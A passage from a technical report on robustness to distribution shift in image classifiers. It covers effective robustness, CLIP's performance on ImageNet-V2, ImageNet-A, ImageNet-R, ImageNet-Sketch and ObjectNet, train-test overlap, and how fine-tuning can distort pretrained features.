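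Miller and colleagues also give a theoretical case in which a line must appear. Two classes of data form round clouds in a space with many dimensions. The shift rescales the distance of the clouds from the centre by α, rescales their spread by γ, and pushes them in a random direction. For any linear classifier that learned nothing about that direction,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

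and the approximation gets better as the number of dimensions grows. The condition about the direction is the interesting part. Pretraining on other data could give a classifier information about the shift, and such a classifier could end up above the line.

Experiments with pretrained models had mixed results. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images got more accurate but stayed on the line. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, fine-tuned networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning also left the usual line, and two CLIP models were slightly above it.

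### Effective robustness

If ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift this well, a higher score on a shifted test set is weak evidence that a method made a model robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the difference between a model's accuracy under shift and the accuracy predicted from its ordinary accuracy.

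Suppose one model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% under shift, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. To say which is more robust, we need to know what an ordinary model with each starting accuracy would have scored under shift.

For this, Taori and colleagues take a set of standard models, which had only the usual ImageNet training data and no special robustness technique. They convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. This scale is very similar to the probit scale. They then fit a straight line that predicts the logit of shifted accuracy from the logit of ordinary accuracy. Converting the prediction back to a percentage gives β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with ordinary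 accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is ordinary accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy under shift. A standard model has a ρ of about zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that the fitted line has slope 1 and intercept −0.5. The calculation for the model with 80% accuracy goes as follows:

- Its logit is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386.
- The line predicts a shifted logit of 1.386 − 0.5 = 0.886.
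- Converted back, this is an accuracy of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.886)) = 70.8%.
- The model scored 75%, so ρ = +4.2 points.

For the other model, the logit is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.197, the predicted shifted logit is 1.697, and the predicted accuracy is 84.5%. The model scored 76%, so ρ = −8.5 points. On this line, an ordinary model is expected to lose 9.2 points from 80% but only 5.5 points from 90%, because both losses equal 0.5 on the logit scale. Comparing drops in raw percentage points, as the relative corruption error of ImageNet-C does, ignores this dependence on the starting accuracy.

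Effective robustness doesn't show which model to use. Someone who had to classify the shifted images would choose the model with a ρ of −8.5, since it gets 76% of them right. A method can also raise ρ by making a model worse on ordinary images and slightly less bad under shift. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness. If f′ is the model f after some robustness method,

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

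which is simply the accuracy under shift that the method gained or lost. A method with positive τ and zero ρ has produced a more accurate model in the ordinary way. With positive ρ and negative τ, the user would have been better off without the method. They count a method as useful only if both are positive.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy under distribution shift. One test used short runs of video frames and scored each model on the frame it handled worst. On one of the two video sets, adversarial training gave versions of ResNet-50 an average effective robustness of +4.3 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. The networks lost less accuracy between frames than expected, but their initial accuracy was so much lower that the network without adversarial training still did better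 on the worst frames.

### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with some robustness technique, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet. Most of the conditions were synthetic, such as the corruptions from ImageNet-C and adversarial attacks. Seven were natural, using unmodified photographs or video frames.

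Robustness to the synthetic conditions carried over poorly to the natural ones. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on corrupted images and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to corruptions carried over better to single video frames, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.52 on the two video sets.

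Their published scores cover the methods developed or tested on ImageNet-C. The table shows accuracy in percent and effective robustness in points. The corruption column averages all the study's corruptions, which include more than the 15 in ImageNet-C.

| Network and training | ImageNet | Corrupted images | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.77 |
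| ResNet-50, ordinary and stylized images | 74.6 | 47.9 | +0.55 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.53 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | +0.73 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.08 |
| ResNeXt-101, ordinary | 79.3 | 49.7 | −0.34 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 79.9 | 65.6 | +0.25 |
| ResNeXt-101, a billion Instagram images | 82.7 | 60.8 | +1.59 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by almost 17 points, but its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 by only 0.7. That gain may be partly noise, since the effective robustness of three ordinarily trained ResNet-50 networks in the same list ranges from −0.77 to −0.36. The ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram images did worse on corrupted images than the ResNeXt-101 trained with the two augmentations, but had higher effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The augmentations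 helped more on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings and other renditions, where they gave ResNet-50 an effective robustness of about 10 points.

The main exception to the negative result was training on larger and more diverse data, which helped only slightly. On ImageNet-V2, the best-performing model, trained on 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23, so more data alone was not enough to improve effective robustness. Training on only part of ImageNet, with fewer images per class or fewer classes, lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness.

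A previous study had found that robustness to changes in colour and brightness correlated at nearly 0.95 with robustness across video frames. Using effective robustness instead, Taori and colleagues found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. They suspect that the earlier correlation arose because both kinds of robustness depended on ordinary accuracy, although the two studies also cleaned their video data differently. They cite a network trained on images with altered colour saturation. It lost 1 point of accuracy under changed saturation, compared with 12 for a baseline, but it lost 18 points across video frames, compared with 19 for the baseline.

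Most of these methods therefore hardly worked on natural shifts, even before large-scale pretraining. The study could show this only because it used test sets and a measure that the methods' developers had not targeted.

The paper's forecast was less accurate. Taori and colleagues noted that even a thousand times more training data did not come close to closing the gap, and concluded that robustness on real data would probably require new algorithmic ideas and a better understanding of how training data affects robustness. The largest gain came the next year from a model that its developers had not designed as a robustness method.

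### CLIP's result in 2021

CLIP's developers measured their own model's effective robustness, averaging over seven natural shifts: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames. Every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than the existing ImageNet models, and the CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted datasets by up to 75%.

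The 75% is an upper figure for an average, and the gain on ImageNet-V2 was smaller. The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNet-V2, a drop of 6.1 points. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts about 64.4% for a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, a drop of nearly 12 points. CLIP therefore closed roughly half the gap. It was more accurate than the previous best model on five of the seven sets, but not on ImageNet-V2, where it scored 70.1% against 80.2%.

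Part of the average gain came from how CLIP is given class names. One of the video sets has a class for people, which ImageNet lacks. An ImageNet model is marked correct on that class only if it predicts "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver", whereas a CLIP user can enter "person". Using each dataset's own class names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few datasets. This helps users, but it isn't evidence that CLIP handles unfamiliar images better.

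The developers then fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's internal features, using the ImageNet training labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy over the seven shifted sets fell slightly, so nearly all of the effective robustness disappeared. Classifiers fitted to only a few labelled examples per class kept some of it, but they kept less as the number of examples grew.

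CLIP's developers did not claim to know why the zero-shot models were so robust. They suggested the large and varied training data, the supervision by text and the absence of ImageNet training as possible causes, and later experiments point mainly to the training data. The size of the effect depended on the test, as *Accuracy on the Line* found only a slight advantage for CLIP on CIFAR-10.

### Which test set counts as ordinary?

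Effective robustness compares two accuracies, one of which must be in-distribution. For the models of 2020, that was usually accuracy on ImageNet, because nearly all of them were trained on it, but CLIP was not. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed how much this difference in training data matters.

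They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP-type models trained on YFCC-15M, a public collection of 15 million images with captions, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. They built a second ordinary test set from YFCC images held out of training, labelled automatically by matching captions to the ImageNet class names. With ImageNet as the ordinary test, the YFCC models were above the ImageNet models' line and looked more robust. When the YFCC set was the ordinary test, the ImageNet models looked more robust.

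A model does worse on an "ordinary" test that doesn't match its training data. The lower score reduces the accuracy predicted for the shifted test, so the model easily exceeds the prediction. Some of CLIP's apparent robustness could come from an ImageNet score that is unusually low for a model of its quality.

Shi and colleagues repair the measure by predicting shifted accuracy from both ordinary accuracies at once. If x is a model's accuracy on one ordinary test set and y its accuracy on the other,

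logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

and effective robustness is again the actual shifted accuracy minus β. The line becomes a plane. They estimate w₁, w₂ and b from models trained on each dataset and on mixtures of the two, so that the plane does not favour either.

Averaged over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, the effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. For CLIP-type models trained on 15 million images from LAION, it fell from 5.96 points to zero. The plane also predicted much better than the line, with R² rising from 0.216 to 0.982 in the comparison of ImageNet and LAION models on ImageNet-R.

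A second predictor improves any fit, so the better test is how well the plane predicts models left out of the fitting. For publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION, adding the second predictor cut the average prediction error from 22.6 points to 2.6. Their effective robustness fell from 22.6 to 1.3 on average, though it was still 7.5 on ImageNet-R. Fine-tuned models whose weights had been averaged with those of the pretrained model also kept part of their advantage, 4.7 points on average. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this, because it is unclear what training distribution an averaged model has.

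They conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. This conclusion depends on how one views the second test set, whose varied web images may include some of the same kinds of picture as the shifted tests. If so, controlling for accuracy on it removes the benefit of varied training data along with the unfair advantage. A researcher should remove both to test whether CLIP's training procedure itself adds robustness, but someone choosing a model for unfamiliar images has no reason to, because that variety makes CLIP-type models more accurate.

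The repair also needs a test set that matches each model's training data, so it cannot be applied directly to models trained on private data, such as OpenAI's CLIP. The experiments therefore used YFCC and LAION models in place of CLIP. Private training data was also a problem for ImageNet-C's training rule. Shi and colleagues also question whether the shifted test sets are still unfamiliar to web-trained models, as the LAION-C paper later did for ImageNet-C.

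### Survival grades

This case has no training method to grade because the researchers tested existing models. The evidence for the test set and the measure ends in 2023, so it does not establish whether researchers still apply them to the models of 2025 and 2026.

- ImageNet-V2: reused for another purpose. Recht and colleagues built it mainly to find out whether years of tuning had overfitted the old test. It became a standard example of a mild natural shift, and Shi and colleagues still used it that way in 2023.
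- Recipe for rebuilding a test: ancestor of a current practice. Writing fresh questions to check language models' scores on older tests follows the same idea.
- Effective robustness: in use for its original purpose as of 2023, but only after a repair. The version with a single test set still works for comparing models trained on the same data. Across different training data it can give opposite answers, and the repaired version needs information that many developers keep private.

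## ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet

ImageNet-V2 was designed to match ImageNet as closely as possible. Four other test sets from 2019 and 2020 use ImageNet's classes but deliberately different pictures. All four exposed failures in models trained on ImageNet. A few years later, researchers used the same sets to work out why CLIP did so much better on them.

### ImageNet-A: photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong

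Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings. They then ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed at most 15 photographs for each kind of confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx. Graduate students then picked clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the network filter, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated confusions, and the students chose 80.

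ImageNet-A has 7,500 unedited photographs. The researchers estimate that their graduate students classify about 90% of them correctly. DenseNet-121, which was not used to filter the photographs, classified about 2% correctly, although ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet pictures of these classes. Many errors seem to come from backgrounds, since networks associated snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. But the photographs share no single visual property, so ImageNet-A isolates images that are difficult for a particular network, not a particular kind of change in the image.

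Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet and found a sharp bend, or "knee", at the accuracy of ResNet-50. Models below that point scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the rate expected from guessing among 200 classes. Above it, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

The simple model that Recht and colleagues used for ImageNet-V2 helps explain the bend. In this model, every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill. Filtering removes most of the images that are easy enough for a classifier with ResNet-50's skill, so weaker networks get almost none of the remaining images right. A slightly stronger network can correctly classify many images that are slightly too difficult for ResNet-50, so its score jumps.

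The bend in the trend near ResNet-50's accuracy makes effective robustness awkward to compute, because no single line describes the ordinary models. It also makes early progress look larger than it was. Hendrycks, Zhao and their co-authors found that data augmentation hardly helped on ImageNet-A, that ten times more training data added less than 10 percentage points, and that better architectures were the promising route. Part of the gain from architectures may reflect the bend, since any change that lifts a network's standard ImageNet accuracy above ResNet-50's also greatly raises its ImageNet-A accuracy.

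The same thing happened with Swag, a language test of commonsense inference that was also filtered against existing models. The best model scored 59% at publication, and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later BERT scored 86%. Taori and colleagues take both cases as evidence that filtering can produce a test that is hard only for the models that existed at the time.

### ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R: drawings, paintings and toys

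Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* to test a training method. The method, patch-wise adversarial regularization (PAR), is meant to make networks recognize objects by their overall structure rather than by local texture or colour. It attaches small side classifiers to an early layer of the network, each trained to identify the object from one patch of the image. The network is trained to classify the whole image correctly while making the side classifiers fail, which should make it rely less on local clues.

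To test this at the scale of ImageNet, they searched Google Images for "sketch of" plus each of the 1,000 class names, restricted the results to black and white, and deleted irrelevant pictures by hand. They aimed for 50 images per class and added flipped and rotated copies to classes that had fewer. Sketches remove colour and most texture but keep the shape, so the set isolates the kind of change PAR was meant to handle.

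PAR raised AlexNet's accuracy on the sketches from 12.0% to 13.1%, a small net gain given how many answers it changed. Both versions classified 5,025 images correctly, while 1,098 were correct only without PAR and 1,617 only with it. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reported 18.1% for AlexNet trained on images whose texture was varied with random filters, and 17.6% for AlexNet trained on Stylized ImageNet. All of these scores are low. The test set quickly became more useful than PAR, partly because it showed how little PAR had achieved.

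ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in the same paper as DeepAugment, covers more styles. It has 30,000 images of 200 classes, including cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, tattoos, sculptures and plush toys. ImageNet had excluded such images by telling its annotators to collect only photographs. The researchers found most of the images on Flickr, paid crowd workers to select the correct ones, and had graduate students check them again. They also added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so a model's results on the two sets are not independent.

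A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of normal ImageNet pictures of these classes and 63.9% of the renditions. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error on renditions to 53.2%, the largest gain in that comparison. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images, lowered it only to 62.8%. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images could help more, but Hendrycks and his co-authors considered this an unfair comparison because Instagram contains renditions and ImageNet excludes them. Before CLIP existed, they had already identified this problem with testing web-trained models on the set.

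### ObjectNet: household objects in unusual positions

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built *ObjectNet* with controls like those in scientific experiments, randomizing backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints so that a classifier could not use them as clues to the object. Crowd workers photographed objects with a phone app, producing 50,000 images in 313 categories. Researchers test ImageNet models on the 18,574 images in the 113 categories that match ImageNet classes. The licence forbids fine-tuning on the images. Classifiers did 40–45% worse on *ObjectNet* than on other benchmarks.

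*ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020) argued that part of this drop came from other objects in the photographs. ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show cluttered rooms, so a network may name an object other than the labelled one. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images and tested six networks on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the full photographs with the same code, and about 10 points higher than the published results. Across the six networks, accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

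While drawing the boxes, Borji also found wrong labels, objects mostly hidden by the hand holding them, and objects that people could hardly recognize. Some categories, such as bath towels, dishrags and hand towels, were hard to tell apart. These problems lower the score that a perfect classifier could reach, although Borji did not count the wrong labels. Barbu and colleagues reported human accuracy of about 95%, but that figure came from a pilot study in which people listed the objects they saw in a scene, which is easier than naming one isolated object. Borji estimated that even if the boxes added 30 points to the best published results, accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. He still recommended ObjectNet as a hard test of generalization.

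Accuracy on ObjectNet follows a more regular trend than accuracy on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found that a linear fit on ImageNet accuracy explained 95% of the variance in standard models' ObjectNet accuracy, so effective robustness has a clear meaning on ObjectNet.

### Why was CLIP robust?

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the amount of training data, the kind of training data, captions in training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss that matches images with texts. They measured effective robustness mainly on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. They left ImageNet-A out of some plots because the trend between ImageNet accuracy and ImageNet-A accuracy bends.

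They ruled out the amount of data by citing the earlier finding that training on only part of a dataset leaves effective robustness unchanged.

Testing the effect of captions required images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so Fang and his co-authors recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training images. They trained one ResNet-50 on these captions with CLIP's method and another on the class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line on the shifted tests and were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

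They also tried to get CLIP's robustness without captions, using YFCC-15M, the Flickr images that Shi and colleagues later used. They trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% over the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

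Text prompts did not explain CLIP's robustness either. In over a hundred experiments with different templates, class names and random words, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing CLIP's predictions with random guesses had the same effect. Three contrastive methods trained on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness, which ruled out the contrastive loss as the cause. The training distribution was the only remaining explanation, and Fang and colleagues concluded that captions help only indirectly, by making it easy to collect varied images without labelling them.

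The comparison of captions and labels is the strongest part of this evidence because it keeps the images fixed. But the best caption-trained model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, or 34.7% with prompt templates added to the captions, so applying the result to OpenAI's CLIP, at 76%, is a large extrapolation. The measure also used ImageNet as the ordinary test, which Shi and colleagues later showed overstates the robustness of models trained on other data. Correcting for this lowers the estimated robustness of CLIP-type models, but it also supports the view that the difference comes from the data.

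The term "training distribution" still covers many properties. A web collection might improve robustness because it is varied, or because it contains images much like those in the test sets.

### Removing the images most like the test

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested the second possibility. It compared images by the cosine similarity between the lists of numbers that a CLIP model computes for them, which is close to 1 for near-identical pictures. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 1,553 images from ImageNet-Sketch, about 3% of the set, while ImageNet's training data contained near-duplicates of only 18. The counts for LAION-400M and ImageNet's training data were 297 and 104 for ImageNet-R, 5 and 10 for ImageNet-A, and both zero for ObjectNet.

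CLIP was also more accurate on images that were more similar to its training data. A LAION-trained model correctly classified 35% of sketches whose nearest neighbour in the training data had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate in that data.

Training images can closely resemble test images without being exact duplicates, so the researchers removed LAION images that were too similar to the test images. They started with a version of LAION already reduced to about 200 million images by removing redundant ones. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the test image. They added ImageNet's training images to the remaining LAION images and trained CLIP from scratch on the combined set.

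The table gives the accuracy of these models in percent. Every CLIP model in it uses the same architecture, a small vision transformer.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only (ResNet-101) | – | 77.2 | 27.6 | 39.8 | 4.5 | 36.6 |
| OpenAI's 400 million | – | 63.4 | 42.3 | 69.2 | 31.4 | 44.1 |
| LAION-400M | – | 62.9 | 49.4 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 43.9 |
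| LAION-200M and ImageNet | – | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 44.0 |
| Same, pruned against Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 22.7 | 44.1 |
| Same, pruned against R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 23.4 | 45.1 |
| Same, pruned against all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 44.4 |

Pruning against ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy as the pruned CLIP would score about 14% on them, so CLIP still had an advantage of about 31 points, down from about 36. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, pruning barely changed accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity between training and test images contributes to CLIP's advantage but cannot be the main explanation for it.

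### Renditions in training still matter

The pruning left many sketches in the training data. For a test image of a dog in pencil, the procedure removes LAION images that resemble it very closely, but other drawings of dogs can stay, as can drawings of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues count 8.9 million images in the pruned LAION data that lie just under the similarity limit for ImageNet-Sketch, compared with about 131,000 in ImageNet. Not all of these need be sketches, but they show how densely LAION covers the area around the test set. The researchers say explicitly that they did not measure performance on a truly unseen domain, which would require a reliable way to label every training image as a rendition or not. It is unclear whether tattoos, or small drawings on objects in ordinary photographs, would count as renditions.

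For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and co-authors built a subset of LAION containing only natural images and trained CLIP on it. They found that a substantial part of CLIP's performance on renditions depends on having renditions in the training data.

The two results are compatible because the first experiment removed only the drawings nearest to the test images and left many others, while the second removed all drawings. Together they suggest that CLIP generalizes well from some drawings to other drawings, but much less well from photographs to drawings. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R were designed to measure generalization from photographs to drawings, which models trained on web-scale data mostly don't need because their training data includes drawings.

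DeepAugment and AugMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36% to 47% without any renditions in training. The small LAION-trained CLIP models score about 73%, which makes the older methods obsolete by this report's standard. But CLIP's task was easier because its training data included renditions, and nobody has shown that pretraining on photographs alone would make the older methods unnecessary.

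### What a score means for a web-trained model

Academic researchers still use these sets. *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (2025) tests models on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses all four to study models that keep adjusting to new data after deployment. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) treats artistic style as a kind of attack. A painting has no original photograph to compare it with, so the study estimates the attack's success by comparing accuracy on ImageNet-R with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from the same 200 classes. These academic papers don't show which of the sets developers report when they release new vision models.

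As with ImageNet-C, web-scale training has made scores on these sets harder to interpret as a measure of robustness. In the table above, OpenAI's CLIP and the LAION-400M model have the same architecture and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but OpenAI's model scores 10 points higher on ImageNet-A and the LAION model scores 7 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch. If both sets measured one general ability to handle unfamiliar images, the same model should do better on both. The differences more likely come from what each model's training data contains.

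The four sets have lost their original meaning to different degrees. For a web-trained model, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R mostly measure how well it recognizes drawings after seeing many of them. Their scores are useful to someone who needs to classify drawings, but they are weak evidence of how the model handles styles that are rare on the web. ImageNet-A is less contaminated, but its images were selected because one kind of network, trained on one dataset, misclassified them, and a model trained on other data will make different mistakes. Some of CLIP's gain on ImageNet-A may only reflect that difference.

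Of the four test sets, ObjectNet is the least affected by overlap with training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no near-duplicates of its images in LAION-400M, which is about as different from ObjectNet as ImageNet is. The small CLIP models still scored about 44%, compared with 37% for a ResNet-101 that was about 14 points better on ImageNet. This is the clearest sign from these sets that varied training data improves robustness by more than familiarity with the test images can explain. Later models may have seen ObjectNet's images in training, since the images are public and newer web collections could include them.

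Label errors are a problem for the ImageNet baseline in these comparisons as well as for ObjectNet. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the images fit more than one class. With the new labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points for supervised models but by 5 to 6 points for multimodal language models, which take both images and text. The paper's summary figures do not establish whether the old labels lower the scores of CLIP-type models in the same way. If the old labels do, CLIP's ordinary accuracy is too low in the older studies and its effective robustness too high.

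### Survival grades

- ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: in use for their original purpose, with a second use in studies of training data. Researchers still report them as tests of generalization, but for web-trained models the scores depend heavily on how many renditions the training data contained.
- ImageNet-A: in use for its original purpose. It still appears in robustness studies from 2025, although its difficulty was tied to ResNet-50 from the start.
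- ObjectNet: in use for its original purpose as of 2023. Its labels are imperfect, but it has the best claim of the four to measure what its makers intended.
- PAR, the method published with ImageNet-Sketch: history only. Other training methods beat it on its own test set within about a year, and the 2023 studies of CLIP use the test set without the method.

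## How the old test sets exposed a new failure in fine-tuned models

CLIP's high scores on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and the other shifted sets came from zero-shot use. Most people who apply such a model to a particular task have labelled examples and fine-tune the model on them to make it more accurate. In 2021, several groups found that fine-tuning can also make the model less accurate under distribution shift.

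Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that models pretrained on larger datasets had effective robustness (accuracy under distribution shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts) partway through fine-tuning but lost it by the time training converged. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, measured this loss of robustness in the best CLIP model after fine-tuning it on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last row shows the results of their repair, explained below.

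| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Final layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning all layers raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.6 points but lowered ImageNet-A accuracy by 12.3. Accuracy also fell on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. It rose by 6.3 points on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's. Anyone who tested only on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 would have concluded that fine-tuning improved the model in general.

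Overlap between web data and the test sets matters less here than in comparisons between CLIP and ImageNet models. The scores before and after fine-tuning come from the same pretrained model, so whatever helped CLIP on drawings before fine-tuning was also available afterwards. The model lost something useful, but we can't tell from the drop whether it was a general ability to handle unfamiliar images or just some of what it had learned about drawings.

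Ordinary accuracy was also a poor guide to the size of the loss. Miller and colleagues had found that, for many kinds of model, accuracy on familiar data closely predicts accuracy under shift. But when Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten passes through the data at two learning rates, the two resulting models differed by 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy and by as much as 8 points in accuracy under shift.

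### Linear probing before full fine-tuning

A classifier of this kind has a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final layer called the head, which uses those numbers to make a prediction. Linear probing trains only the head. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared it with full fine-tuning, which trains both parts, on ten distribution shifts. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on familiar data and 59.3% under shift, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. With a mid-sized CLIP model, linear probing was about 18 points more accurate on both ImageNet-R (70.6% against 52.4%) and ImageNet-A (45.7% against 27.8%).

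Their explanation is that fine-tuning distorts the pretrained features. They illustrate it with a model that has two inputs and one feature. To use invented numbers, suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The feature extractor computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is correct except for scale. The head multiplies this feature by v. The input x₂ is always zero in the fine-tuning data and varies only in the shifted data.

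- Linear probing changes only v. It fits the training data when v = 2, and the model then computes 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is also correct on the shifted data.
- Full fine-tuning, with the head starting at v = 0, changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. It never changes b₂, because an input of zero produces no gradient. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps b₁² − v² constant, here at 1, so training ends with v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The model computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training data perfectly and is wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero.
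- Full fine-tuning that starts from the linear-probing solution, v = 2, has no training error to correct, so it changes nothing.

The third procedure, linear probing followed by full fine-tuning, is called LP-FT. In the second procedure, v rises from 0 to 1.25 without reaching 2, so stopping early would not help. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good, the head starts at random, and the shifted data vary in directions missing from the training data, full fine-tuning has positive error under shift throughout training.

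LP-FT averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, better than linear probing or full fine-tuning alone. The published averages imply that it scored about 61% over the four ImageNet test sets, compared with 58% for linear probing and 48% for full fine-tuning. Practitioners had already used LP-FT as a rule of thumb, but not to improve robustness.

The direct evidence for distortion is mixed. The theory predicts that fine-tuning moves the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. On one dataset of animal pictures, the average movement was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, a small difference in the predicted direction. LP-FT moved the familiar features much less, by 0.0011. Full fine-tuning was also less accurate than linear probing on the shifted data (61.3% against 67.1%) even when Kumar and colleagues used that data to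 choose when to stop training, as the theory predicts.

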